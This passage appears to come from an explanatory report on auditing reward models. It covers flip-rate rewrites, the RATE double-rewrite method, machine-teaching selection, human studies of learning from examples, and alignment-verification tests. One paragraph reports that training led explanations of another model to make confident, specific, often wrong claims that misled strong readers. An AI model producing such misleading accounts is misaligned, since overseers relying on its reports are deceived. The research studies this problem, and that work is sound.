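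An attribute's flip rate is the share of response pairs in which rewriting a response to change that attribute flips the reward model's preference. Jiang and colleagues calculated flip rates for three reward models on three datasets. They started with 500 pairs from each dataset and kept those on which all three models preferred the same response. Only one of the models, DeBERTa-large-v2, was trained on the harmlessness dataset. On that dataset, it was most sensitive to rewrites that made a winning response more harmful, less evasive, less private or less neutral. This suggests that flip rates can detect real differences between reward models.

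Flip rates also depend on how close in reward the original pairs were. A rewrite that lowers the reward by one point will flip a lead of 0.5 but not a lead of 3. We can therefore compare the flip rates of two attributes on the same pairs, but a higher flip rate on another dataset may only mean that its pairs were closer.

### Choosing the most typical comparison

The flip rates give an overall ranking of the 15 attributes. Each comparison also has its own ranking, based on how far each rewrite moved the reward in the expected direction. Jiang and colleagues choose the comparison whose own ranking best matches the overall one. They measure the match with Kendall's τ:

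τ = (pairs of attributes in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs of attributes

Fifteen attributes make 105 pairs. If two rankings put 90 of them in the same order and 15 in the opposite order, τ is (90 − 15)/105, or about 0.71. τ ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The researchers calculate τ separately for the rewrites of the winner and the loser, and pick the comparison where the two values have the highest sum.

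For DeBERTa-large-v2 on the harmlessness data, this procedure chose a question about betting on dog fights. The winning response, which avoided answering, lost to the other response when GPT-4o rewrote it to discuss the fights or to go off topic, as expected from the overall flip rates. But rewriting it with disrespectful language raised its reward.

Jiang and colleagues followed this up with 110 similar minimal pairs, in which GPT-4o had inserted "the hell" into replies such as "What do you mean?" DeBERTa-large-v2 scored the rude version higher in 56 percent of the pairs. The other two models did so in 51 and 75 percent, and two newer reward models with 8 billion parameters did so in 30 and 15 percent. The dog-fight example had revealed a possible preference, and these pairs showed how common it was in each model.

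The same procedure can find a comparison that is typical of two reward models at once. In one such case, both DeBERTa models preferred a response that avoided giving private information about a phone number. Making that response less appropriate or less assertive flipped the older model's preference. Of the five rewrites that most lowered the newer model's reward, only those for sensitivity and informativeness flipped its preference. The original pair alone does not show that the two models' shared preference depended on different qualities of the response.

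Unlike the robot-teaching methods, this procedure has no learner model. It looks for a typical comparison, whereas SCOT looks for comparisons that together exclude every wrong set of weights. Several typical comparisons may be almost the same, so showing all of them could teach little more than showing one. The procedure works for picking a single illustration, but picking a set also requires a rule that accounts for what the reader has already seen.

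The flip rates also give some evidence against a single weight for each attribute. If the reward were linear and rewriting changed an attribute by the same amount in both directions, the attributes whose changes most often made winners lose would also most often make losers win. But the two rankings agreed only weakly, with τ between 0.03 and 0.49 across the three models and three datasets. However, rewriting may not be symmetrical, because it is easier to put an error into a correct answer than to correct a wrong one.

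### How often a rewrite flips the preference

A comparison is more useful for this method if at least one rewrite of each response flips the preference. The table shows how often Jiang and colleagues achieved this on 150 test comparisons per dataset. In the last column, GPT-4o made random changes instead of targeting particular attributes.

| Dataset | Winner's rewrites | Loser's rewrites | Both | Both, random changes |
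|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, short dialogues | 76% | 85% | 69% | 22% |
| Helpfulness, short dialogues | 81% | 98% | 80% | 21% |
| HelpSteer2, long answers | 83% | 39% | 33% | 4% |

The method did much better than random changes, but on long answers it usually failed to make the losing answer win. Answers in HelpSteer2 average about 800 words, so editing one attribute may leave most of the text unchanged. The researchers had also kept only pairs in which one answer had higher human ratings on all five of the dataset's criteria, and improving one attribute may not be enough to close that gap.

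Larger edits can flip more preferences, but they are less informative because the results no longer show which attributes matter most if nearly every rewrite flips the preference. When the researchers removed the instruction to work around particular words, they still found counterfactuals for both responses in 80 percent of the helpfulness comparisons, but the share with semifactuals for both responses fell from 74 to 13 percent.

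These are early results on small reward models. The three models in the main experiments have 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, and the researchers tried the two larger models only on the dog-fight example and the rude replies. The coverage figures may not hold for current reward models or when newer language models do the rewriting.

### Why rewrites change more than intended

A rewrite that flips the preference doesn't prove that the intended attribute was responsible. Jiang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to change the attribute and also to make the response better or worse than its rival, which invites other changes. A version of the prompt in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) adds an instruction to change nothing else.

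Telling a language model to change only one property of a text is not enough. Reber and colleagues gave GPT-4o this instruction, but it almost always corrected typos as well. In one test, they checked whether starting a movie review with a vowel affects its reward, which it presumably doesn't. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these began with a misspelled sentence starting with "It" and had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great" and corrected the spelling, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points, but the typos probably account for the whole difference.

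### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues' method, Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators (RATE), has the language model rewrite the text a second time to restore the original property. It then compares the two rewrites, leaving out the original. In the example, the second rewrite started with "It" again but kept the corrected spelling. Its reward was also −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel was zero.

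To see why this works, suppose the property is worth t points and the side effects of rewriting are worth e points. Let b be the reward for everything else. For a response that has the property to begin with, the rewards are:

- original: b + t
- first rewrite, without the property: b + e
- second rewrite, with the property again: b + t + e

If a response has the property, the first rewrite removes it and the second restores it. The original's score minus the first rewrite's score is t − e, which mixes the property's effect, t, with the effect of rewriting, e. The second rewrite's score minus the first's is t. If a response lacks the property, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it, so the first rewrite's score minus the second's is t. RATE averages these differences between the two rewrites over many responses.

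The method assumes that rewriting has the same side effects on average whether it adds or removes the property, and that these side effects change the reward by the same amount whether or not the text has the property. For example, GPT-4o corrects typos both when adding the property and when removing it, which fits the first assumption.

Other side effects depend on the direction of the rewrite. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who used RATE to build their pairs, give an example sentence about the benefits of exercise. The longer version adds jogging, cycling, a daily minimum of 30 minutes and a mention of cortisol. Shortening it would take these out, so the two versions differ in detail and jargon as well as length. Rewriting twice doesn't remove these differences, because the additions appear only in the long version.

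The second assumption can fail too. In their work on hedging, Fein and colleagues found that the same change in wording can have opposite effects on different questions, and other properties may interact in a similar way. Reber and colleagues prove that the method works when both assumptions hold, but do not claim that they always do.

### How well the correction works

When Reber and colleagues increased the share of misspelled words in the reviews that started with a vowel, two simpler methods gave increasingly negative estimates of the effect of starting with a vowel on the reward, while the estimate from RATE stayed near zero. One of the simpler methods compared the average rewards of the original reviews, and the other compared each review with a single rewrite.

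In another test, the researchers replaced the reward model with a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative, and estimated how much a review's length affected the classifier's output. The true effect should be close to zero. They selected sets of 9,374 reviews in which longer reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. The estimate from the averages of the original reviews changed a great deal across these sets. The estimate from single rewrites started near zero but drifted downward, and RATE's estimate stayed the same.

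For real reward models, nobody knows the true effects. RATE gave much smaller estimates than simple averages for length, complexity and helpfulness, and larger ones for sentiment. In developing its reward model, the company NCSOFT had tried to correct several suspected biases in another model, FsfairX, including a bias toward length. By RATE's estimates, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the NCSOFT model may have started to penalize complexity.

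Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known preference for long responses may come mainly from uncontrolled comparisons. The results of Bharadwaj and colleagues fit a weaker version of this claim, because their reward models still modestly preferred longer responses on pairs built with the same double rewriting. Some of that preference may be due to the added detail.

The effect of a property can also depend on which responses we start from. Reber and colleagues found that removing a property from responses that had it could change the reward by a substantially different amount than adding it to responses that lacked it. Because their method corrects for some side effects of rewriting, their result supports the asymmetry in the flip rates.

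The side effects of rewriting need to cancel only on average, but a reader sees individual pairs. In one movie review, GPT-4o changed "girlfriend" to "ex-girlfriend" in the first rewrite and kept the change in the second, so the two rewrites still matched. Other pairs may not match as well, so someone should read each one before using it as an example. Comparing two rewrites is still safer than comparing a rewrite with an original. *RewardExplainer* checks its explanations against the originals, so any polish from rewriting makes it easier for a behavior to pass the check when the rewrite adds it and harder when the rewrite removes it.

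### Choosing from a finite pool

Greedy selection works for text once there is a finite pool of candidates, and its 63 percent guarantee still holds. But the guarantee is relative only to the best set in that pool, and an unsampled text might be far more informative.

The pool should include more than minimal pairs. Readers who see only which response won can learn from a minimal pair whether a property counts for or against a response, but not how much it matters. For the toy grader, the three minimal pairs show that correctness, length and flattery all have positive weights. This determines the winner in seven of the 13 comparisons, but not in the six where different properties favor different responses. If readers also saw the scores, they could read each weight of a linear reward directly from the difference in score within a minimal pair.

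Without scores, the pool also needs pairs that trade one feature off against another. A language model can make such a pair by rewriting one response twice, once to be longer and once to be more flattering. With 14 features, there are 14 kinds of minimal pair and 91 kinds of trade-off, so 20 prompts for each kind would make a pool of 2,100 pairs. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, since Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 movie reviews twice.

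The reward model then scores both responses in every pair. Its rankings may not all fit one set of weights, so a selection algorithm that requires weights consistent with every pair may find none. One solution is to select only from pairs on which the surrogate and the reward model agree, and to report how many pairs this leaves out. If they disagree on 200 of the 2,100 pairs, a reader who knows the features and reasons exactly can learn from a teaching set to predict the winner in the other 1,900. That reader will predict the wrong winner in the remaining 200.

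The 1 percent limit doesn't apply to such a pool, because the rewrites are not a random sample of a language model's responses. To make a claim about those responses, an auditor has to draw a separate random sample of them and check the chosen examples against it.

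## What human readers learn from the examples

A selection algorithm picks examples for an imagined reader, and a real reader may draw different conclusions from them. The most direct evidence about real readers comes from robot teaching, where conditions are favorable because the reward is linear in a handful of features that people either know or can see.

### Readers who reason approximately

An exact reader rejects a set of weights as soon as the car departs from the best drive under those weights. Huang and colleagues doubted that passengers can do this, because passengers don't know the car's exact position and speed and may not notice that one drive is slightly worse than another. The researchers therefore described several approximate readers, who compare the drive they see with the drive they would expect under a candidate set of weights.

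An approximate reader can use the distance d between these two drives in either of two ways. Hard elimination rejects a candidate if d is greater than a tolerance τ, and otherwise keeps it. Soft elimination never rejects a candidate completely, but multiplies its probability by

e^(−λd)

where a larger λ makes the reader stricter. Huang and colleagues also tried three measures of distance:

- Reward: how much less the observed drive earns under the candidate weights than the best drive would. This describes a reader who has trouble comparing totals.
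- Position: how far apart the two drives are, on average, at each moment. This describes a reader who confuses drives that look alike.
- Strategy: zero if both drives follow the same strategy, such as merging behind the other car, and infinite if they don't.

Hard and soft elimination are the same under the strategy measure, so there are five different models.

In the lane-change example, merging behind scored 3 on distance to the other car and 1 on speed, while cutting in scored 1 on distance and 3 on speed. With candidate weights of 1 on distance and 1.1 on speed, cutting in earns 4.3 and merging behind earns 4.1, so an exact reader who sees the car merge behind rejects these weights. By the reward measure, d is 0.2, so a reader with a tolerance of 0.5 keeps them, and a soft reader with λ = 1 multiplies their probability by 0.82.

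The same tolerance undermines the teaching set for the toy grader. In its closest pair, a correct response beats a longer and more flattering one by 0.1. The pair is meant to rule out a wrong grader with weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, which would prefer the other response by 0.1. A reader with a tolerance of 0.2 keeps the wrong grader. A soft reader with λ = 1 multiplies the wrong grader's probability by 0.90, and would need about 23 such pairs to consider it ten times less likely relative to the true grader.

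Huang and colleagues assumed that people can learn but need several examples, and set τ and λ on that basis instead of fitting them to human data. They chose the values that made the selector show the most drives while still raising the probability of the true weights by at least 0.1 after the first drive.

### What people learned from the drives

The study recruited 191 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person watched drives chosen for one of six readers, either the exact one or one of the five approximate ones. Thirty people could not name the car's two possible goals afterward and were excluded, leaving 161. For each of six new traffic situations, participants chose among four drives and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score was the confidence rating if the answer was right and the negative of that rating if it was wrong.

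The group taught as exact readers saw only one drive. The other groups saw more, but the number of drives barely correlated with performance (0.03). Position was the best measure of distance and reward the worst, though the differences were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Hard and soft elimination did about equally well. The best model combined position with hard elimination.

To test whether choosing examples helps, Huang and colleagues recruited another 33 people, kept 28, and showed them eight drives from random situations. To avoid an unusually informative or uninformative sequence, they generated 1,000 random sequences and used the one of median informativeness. The p-values below give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods taught equally well.

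| Comparison of test scores | p-value |
|---|---|
| Best approximate model against exact model | 0.025 |
| Best approximate model against random drives | 0.23 |
| Best approximate model, covering every strategy, against random drives | 0.049 |
| Random drives covering every strategy against random drives | 0.159 |

The drives chosen for an exact reader seemed to teach people less than random ones did. A minimal teaching set for a text reward model may have the same problem when shown to people.

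The evidence for the approximate model is weaker than it appears from the first row, because the researchers picked it as the best of five after seeing the scores. A standard correction for five comparisons would require a p-value below 0.01. They also acknowledge that the full-coverage result is significant only before such a correction.

### One strategy without its opposite

Huang and colleagues added coverage after noticing a pattern in the wrong answers. People did well on strategies they had seen. But people who had seen the car merge only in front seemed to conclude that it always merges in front, and they did worse on merging behind than people who had seen neither kind of merge.

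For each strategy, the researchers then counted the examples each group had seen. If a group had seen none, they counted examples of the opposite strategy as negative. This count correlated with performance on the matching test at 0.83. The researchers recruited 63 more people, kept 53, and showed them at least one drive for each of the eight strategies. They report that coverage helped overall, with a p-value of 0.07, but the F statistic printed beside it, 1.82, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.18.

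Readers of response pairs could make the same mistake. Someone who sees three pairs in which the longer response wins may conclude that longer responses always win. A set of only minimal pairs invites this conclusion because it shows each property winning and never losing. The toy grader's teaching set happens to avoid the problem. Flattery wins one pair and loses the other two, and length wins one and loses one. Correctness only wins, but a reader who concludes that it always wins would be right about the toy grader.

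### What people expect to see next

An example can also inform readers by contradicting what they expect. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes a delivery robot whose reward function penalizes crossing mud as much as taking three extra steps, so it takes a two-step detour around some mud. A person who sees this may think the robot would take almost any detour to avoid mud. The best next demonstration therefore shows the robot driving straight through mud when avoiding it would take four extra steps.

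Standard methods such as SCOT would not choose the demonstration for that reason. They compare the robot's route with routes that take one wrong step and then continue optimally. Some of these routes make no sense under any reward, such as one that starts around the mud and then enters it. Lee and colleagues instead sampled weights a person might still think are correct, worked out the robot's best route under each, and chose the demonstration whose contrast with those routes ruled out the most weights. They then updated their estimate of the person's beliefs and repeated the process.

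The researchers tested this on 216 people, removing four as outliers. They used three tasks, each with three features, and told participants what the features were. After five or seven demonstrations, participants had to draw the robot's best route in six new environments. A test counted as hard if few of the weights that a person might still think possible would lead to the right route. People solved 86 percent of easy tests, 71 percent of medium ones and 40 percent of hard ones, so the measure of difficulty worked well.

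Half the participants saw examples that introduced the features gradually, a technique called feature scaffolding. The table shows the share of correct routes.

| How examples were chosen | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast with one-step changes | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| Contrast with one-step changes, features introduced gradually | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Contrast with people's expectations | 75% | 42% | 63% |
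| Contrast with people's expectations, features introduced gradually | 91% | 45% | 68% |

On average, examples that contradicted expectations raised performance on hard tests from 37 to 44 percent and lowered it on easy tests from 90 to 83 percent. They made no significant difference overall. People also found them more tiring and rewatched them more often. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few examples may have differed too much from what people expected.

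Feature scaffolding had no significant effect overall either, and the researchers note that three features may be too few for it to matter. It may have helped when examples contradicted expectations. In those cases, people did much better on easy tests if the features were introduced gradually. But to keep the number of demonstrations equal, the researchers gave the lower-scoring group, which scored 75 percent, less informative demonstrations in two of the three tasks, so scaffolding may not explain the whole gap.

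### More features and more work

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), telling people the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity. This was contrary to Sanneman and Shah's earlier expectation that demonstrations would work better than lists of features as rewards became more complex. People did more mental work and understood the reward less well when it had more features. Giving them all or nearly all the information about the reward also increased mental work. Merging features into broader concepts supported understanding better than anything except direct information, and it reduced mental work in complex settings.

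Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, measured the trade-off. They gave each cell of a five-by-five grid a reward and showed people heat maps that merged the cells into one to eight regions. Complexity is the amount of information a map keeps about the cells, which is 3 bits for eight equally likely regions and zero for a single region. Distortion is the average squared error when predicting each cell's reward from its region.

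In a grid with random rewards, distortion had a correlation of −0.83 with how well people ranked features by importance and −0.68 with the quality of the routes they planned. Complexity had a correlation of 0.53 with workload. In a grid where rewards changed smoothly, the correlation between complexity and workload was 0.23 and not significant, but it was significant across both grids combined. Each analysis had only 45 participants.

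In another task, the map showed the rewards of colors, and people had to apply them to a separate grid. Lower distortion still improved their rankings but had no significant effect on their routes. Chance may explain part of this, because some people found the best route by guessing. Sanneman and colleagues also blame the extra step of carrying information from the map to the grid. Readers of response pairs always face such a step, because they have to apply what they learned from one pair to another on a different subject.

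### Six possible causes

Lee and colleagues told their participants which features mattered, but a reader of response pairs usually has to guess. Suppose the winner is longer, more accurate, more polite, more specific, better formatted and more confident than the loser, and the reader considers each of these equally likely to be the only reason it won. The pair fits all six explanations, so the reader can't rule any of them out. If the two responses differ only in length and the longer one wins, length is the only one of the six explanations that remains.

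The difference affects how well a reader can predict the winners of new pairs. Suppose each of the six properties is equally likely to favor either response, independently of the others. A reader who picks one explanation at random has a 1 in 6 chance of picking the true one and predicting every winner. Otherwise, the reader is right half the time, so the expected accuracy is 58 percent. A reader who uses all six and picks the response that is ahead on more of them is right 66 percent of the time, but has to check six properties in every pair. After the minimal pair, the reader checks one property and gets every pair right.

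More ordinary pairs help only if the winner in some of them is ahead on some of the six properties but not others. If the winner is ahead on all six in each of ten pairs, the reader still has six possible explanations for why it won.

A real reward model responds to several properties at once, so a minimal pair is less decisive. Suppose any combination of the six properties might matter, and each one that matters favors the winner. The ordinary pair then fits all 63 combinations. The minimal pair fits 32, because it shows the reader that length matters but nothing about the other five properties. The reader must also trust that only the length changed, and rewriting often changes more than that.

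### How many variables people can combine

Halford, Baker and colleagues tested how many variables people can consider together in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They used interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, especially when the cake is carrot rather than chocolate. Thirty academics and graduate students experienced with such data looked at bar charts and tried to choose the wording that correctly described each one. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three variables and four, and with five variables people did no better than chance. Confidence also fell, according to the University of Queensland (2005).

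Despite this limit, people may still be able to learn more than four features. In a linear reward, the effect of length is the same whatever the other features are, so a reader can consider each feature separately and add up the results. Doing this for 14 features is tiring, but it differs from the task Halford and colleagues set.

The limit does apply when the weight on a property changes with the context. AllenAI-Llama-8B's treatment of hedging depended on the kind of question and on whether the model ranked the answers correctly, so a reader had to combine three variables. If it also depended on whether the user had suggested the answer, the reader would have to combine four. Better examples are unlikely to help many people combine more than that. An auditor could instead teach one kind of question at a time, which holds that variable fixed.

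### Predicting text models from examples

Researchers have not tested people on reward models in this way, but they have tested them on simpler text models. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, recruited 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. The model labeled excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative. In one test, students saw 16 excerpts with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new ones without looking back. They then saw the same 16 excerpts with explanations and predicted again. Half the test cases were ones the model got wrong, so students could not do well just by judging the reviews correctly.

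Before seeing explanations, students predicted the text model's output correctly 62.7 percent of the time, averaged over this test and another in which they predicted the effect of an edit. They were correct 70.7 percent of the time for a model that predicted income from a table of personal data. None of the five kinds of explanation made a significant difference for text. The changes ranged from −1.9 to +3.8 points, with margins of error of about 9 to 13 points, so a useful improvement could have gone unnoticed. The study also had no group without examples, so it doesn't show how much students learned from the 16 excerpts.

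One result gives more support to minimal pairs. When students predicted the effect of an edit, explanations that compared the input with a similar known case raised accuracy by 9.5 points (p = 0.032). This figure combines the text and income tasks and was the only significant result among ten comparisons of that kind.

In a similar study, *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), 30 crowdworkers each read 40 movie reviews with explanations, then predicted a model's output on 20 more. Their accuracy was 68 and 69 percent with two standard kinds of explanation and 75 percent with random explanations, though the differences were not significant. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) proposes letting people edit a text and see how the prediction changes, which would also be easy to do with a reward model. A reader who suspects that length matters could shorten a response and check whether its score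 changes.

These studies used small classifiers that predate current language models, and people guessed one of two labels for a short text, so the percentages may not hold for reward models that compare long responses. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, studied newer models and found that a model's own explanations helped users predict its news summaries, but left much more room for improvement with medical suggestions. They suspect that such tests suit skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. Readers of response pairs might likewise learn easily that a reward model prefers lists but struggle to learn that it prefers medical accuracy, because they often can't tell which response is accurate.

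### Expecting the model to agree

People who don't know what a model will do tend to assume that it will do what they would. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) measured this with ResNet-50, an image classifier. Participants saw a picture and predicted which of two categories the classifier would choose. Without any explanation, they were right 85 percent of the time when the classifier was correct, but only 33 percent when it was wrong.

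Another group also saw two example pictures from each category and heat maps of the areas that influenced the classifier. Yang and colleagues chose the examples using a machine learner as a stand-in for the participant, and counted a set as helpful if it led this learner to the classifier's answer. People's accuracy rose from 33 to 44 percent when the classifier was wrong and fell from 85 to 79 percent when it was right. Because the test contained twice as many wrong classifications as correct ones, overall accuracy rose from 49.8 to 55.0 percent.

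Whole examples mainly confirmed what people already believed. Helpful examples led to better predictions than random ones when the classifier was correct, but made no significant difference when it was wrong. Most of the improvement in predicting mistakes came from the heat maps, because they showed when the classifier was using the wrong part of a picture.

Readers can appear to understand a reward model when they are only projecting their own preferences onto it. Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on 39.4 percent of pairs. A reader who shares the majority's taste and uses it to predict the models' choices would be right 60.6 percent of the time without learning anything about the models. But that reader would miss every disagreement, which is usually what an auditor is looking for.

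### When prediction is enough

The task may be easier than all this suggests. Huang and colleagues ask people only to predict what the car will do, not to state the reward, and a reader who credits the wrong property may still predict well. If longer responses are nearly always more detailed, someone who thinks the model rewards length will pick the response the model prefers almost every time, even if it rewards detail. People also have far more practice with text than with simulated traffic, and they can notice a condescending tone or a padded paragraph without having a name for it.

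This argument is strongest for ordinary responses that resemble the examples and weaker for those a language model writes after training against the reward. That training might produce long responses with little detail, and the two explanations would then predict different winners.

Practice can also make projection worse. In the image study, people who were more familiar with the categories were better at predicting the classifier's correct answers but worse at predicting its mistakes. If the same is true of text, practiced readers will easily predict a reward model's preferences when they share them and have the most trouble when they don't.

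### Adapting the examples

Of the changes a teacher could make, showing both directions has the best support, because Huang and colleagues found that people did worse after seeing only one direction. It doesn't necessarily take many more examples. Suppose a surrogate has 14 features, each with a positive weight. Sorting them by weight and comparing each with the next takes 13 pairs, and each pair shows one property winning and another losing. Adding a minimal pair for the lightest feature makes 14, the smallest possible teaching set for 14 features. These pairs show the order of the weights, but not whether the heaviest feature outweighs the next two together.

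The case for teaching a few features at a time is less direct. In Sanneman and Shah's experiments, rewards with more features were harder to understand, but in Lee and colleagues' study, introducing features gradually had no overall effect. That study used three features, so it is weak evidence about a list of 14. Isolating a few features is also harder with text. A robot's map can leave out the mud, but a response always has some length, tone and format, so the teacher has to keep these the same in both responses while teaching something else.

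A caption that names the feature, such as "the winner is more specific", reduces the six possible explanations for an ordinary pair to one, if the reader believes it. In the image study, people did slightly better when the pictures had real category names instead of "Category A" and "Category B". Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested 124 people on a simple strategy game. Some saw bars that broke down the program's expected rewards by type, some saw maps of what it was attending to, and some saw both. Only those who saw both understood the program significantly better than those who saw neither.

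For text, this suggests naming the property and marking the words that express it. *RewardExplainer* already produces the information needed to do this. For each proposed behavior, it identifies phrases in the response as evidence and tells the rewriting model to begin its edits there. It also lets that model return nothing when it can't make a suitable edit, which would help filter out pairs that no caption could describe accurately. The researchers did not test whether people learn from such captions.

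A wrong caption could be worse than no caption, because the reader may stop looking for other differences. More than half of RewardExplainer's proposals failed at least one of its two editing checks, so a teacher should use only proposals that passed both, preferably on many prompts.

There is little evidence for ordering examples by increasing difficulty, though it is a natural choice. Every group in Lee and colleagues' study saw examples in roughly increasing order of informativeness, so there was no shuffled group for comparison. The researchers' earlier attempt at this kind of ordering did not produce significant learning gains. For response pairs, a teacher could start with pairs in which one response scores far higher and end with close comparisons. The pairs on which a surrogate is least reliable would then at least come last.

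### A language model in place of the reader

Testing every set of examples on people is slow, so researchers often use a model instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model to predict another's outputs, once with explanations and once without. The difference in accuracy measures how much the explanations help. The same calculation would work for a teaching set. A language model would predict the reward model's choices on new pairs, with and without seeing the chosen pairs, and the measure would be its accuracy with them minus its accuracy without them.

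Whether an explanation helps can depend on which model plays the reader. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five language models, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, to test explanations of another model's behavior. After training meant to improve them, the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. They helped the weak readers but hurt the strong ones, so a teacher who tested only a weak reader would have approved them.

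The image study shows a more worrying failure. The machine learner's estimate of a set's helpfulness predicted people's accuracy when the classifier was correct but not when it was wrong, so it couldn't guide the teaching of behavior that people found surprising. A language model might have the same weakness with text, because reward models start as language models and may share its preferences. It could then predict a strange choice by projecting its own preferences, and its accuracy wouldn't show whether a person could learn to expect that choice. It also doesn't get tired, so it can't show when a set contains too many features for a person to follow.

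A stand-in could instead learn from data on how people generalize. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) collected such data on people's beliefs about what a language model can do, and found that their generalizations are predictable. The pattern describes people on average and may change as they gain experience, but similar data on response pairs would give a selector a learner model based on real readers. Until someone collects that data, a teacher needs to compare the stand-in with people directly. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a design that would allow this comparison, giving human users and language models the same task before and after they see explanations.

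## Testing whether the chosen examples worked

The last step is to test readers on choices they haven't seen. Roboticists have worked out how short such a test can be, although in their version a person tests a robot.

### A driver's test for robots

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) wanted a kind of "driver's test" that a person could use to check whether a robot's reward agrees with their own. A tester shows the robot examples and asks for the answers, which a teacher would have provided.

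A robot is exactly aligned with a person if its behavior is the best possible under the person's reward. A looser standard allows it to lose up to ε from any starting situation s:

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε

Here V*(s) is the most that any behavior could earn from s under the person's reward, and V(s) is what the robot's behavior earns.

The main theorem assumes that the robot acts optimally for some reward of its own and that both rewards are weighted sums of the same k features. A short test can then prove exact alignment if the tester can ask for any one of four things.

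| What the tester asks for | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| The robot's weights | 1 |
| The robot's reward in particular states | At most k |
| The long-run value the robot assigns to states and actions | At most k(d + 1), if an action can lead to at most d different states |
| Which of two behaviors the robot prefers | Enough to narrow the possible weights to aligned ones |

With the first three kinds of question, the tester learns or works out the robot's weights, w′. The robot passes if

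w′ · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) > 0

for every situation s, every action a that is best under the person's reward, and every worse action b. As before, μ lists the expected feature totals. These are the half-space constraints of robot teaching, except that the inequality is strict, so a robot with all its weights at zero fails.

Preference questions test the same kind of constraint without revealing the weights. In one example, a robot on an island earns 50 for reaching its goal and loses 1 for each ordinary cell it crosses and 50 for each water cell. Two questions are enough to check that the robot would rather reach the goal than keep crossing ordinary cells, and that it prefers ordinary cells to water.

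A teaching set can therefore also serve as a test. If a grader uses only correctness, length and flattery, and picks the right winner in the toy grader's three teaching pairs, it must also pick the right winner in the other ten comparisons.

### How well the robot tests worked

Brown and colleagues tried their tests on simulated grids, each with 50 robots whose rewards differed from the tester's. The tests based on a robot's weights or preferences caught every misaligned robot, but those based only on its moves sometimes let one pass. The experiment included no aligned robots, so it couldn't measure how often a test would wrongly fail one.

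A driving experiment included both kinds. A program had a simulated person compare pairs of drives, turned the answers into a test, and used it to classify other reward functions as aligned or misaligned. About half were aligned, so guessing would have been right half the time. The best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one used only six of the 100 comparisons the program had collected. Collecting more than 50 comparisons improved accuracy very little.

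The researchers also ran a pilot study using their own preferences, in which accuracy peaked at 72 percent. They decided whether each reward was truly aligned by looking at a drive it produced. They admit that this procedure is unjustified, because a reward that produces one reasonable drive may still fail in situations that drive didn't include.

### Why text gets no certificate

The proof needs shared features because the tester uses them to turn each answer into a constraint on the robot's weights. Suppose the four-feature grader, which also gives 0.5 for bullet points, takes the three-question test on responses without bullets. It answers all three correctly and passes. It then scores a longer, wrong response with bullets above a correct one, because 0.5 + 0.5 is more than 0.8. The tester's own reward would score the correct response higher.

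Brown and colleagues defend the assumption in three ways. First, they say that features can be arbitrarily complex, but this doesn't help a reader who can't perceive them. Second, they say that robots can detect when their features fail to explain a person's input and ask for a new feature. An auditor can do something similar by studying the pairs that a surrogate gets wrong. Third, they argue that a test based on imperfect features can still be useful. That is reasonable, but someone then has to measure how often the test is wrong.

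Another proof doesn't require linear features. It shows that two specially built environments are enough to verify approximate alignment across all environments with the same states and reward. But the tester has to see what the robot would do in every state of both environments. For text, that would mean listing every prompt and response, which nobody can do.

Brown and colleagues suggest that a machine might one day use such tests on people, which is close to what an auditor needs. However, the theorem assumes perfect rationality, and people aren't perfectly rational. Without that assumption, no finite number of observed actions can prove exact alignment, because a robot that acts at random could choose correctly every time by chance. Similarly, a reader who guesses has a 1 in 8 chance of passing a test with three response pairs.

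For text, we can still measure an error rate on a specified pool of questions. Suppose readers give 150 independent answers about pairs drawn at random from a pool of cooking questions, and 120 are right. Their accuracy is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 73 to 86 percent. That result applies to cooking questions from the same source, and we would need to test readers again on tax advice.

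### One audit from start to finish

Suppose an auditor has to work out what the four-feature grader rewards but hasn't thought of bullets. The grader gives 0.8 for correctness, 0.5 for length, 0.2 for flattery and 0.5 for bullets. A program can measure length by counting characters, as Shinoda and colleagues do, but a person or a language model has to judge correctness and flattery.

Two responses can differ by −1, 0 or 1 on each of the four properties, which makes 40 distinct comparisons. Two of these are exact ties, so the pool contains the other 38. The auditor fits a three-feature surrogate to the grader's choices by logistic regression. Its weights come out at about 4.2 for correctness, 2.6 for length and 1.2 for flattery, which is close to the true proportions. The surrogate picks the right winner in 33 of the 38 comparisons, or 87 percent. It has no basis for choosing when the responses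 differ only in bullets, and it gets these four wrong:

| The grader's choice | The surrogate's choice |
|---|---|
| Has bullets | More flattering |
| More flattering, has bullets | Longer |
| Wrong, longer, has bullets | Correct |
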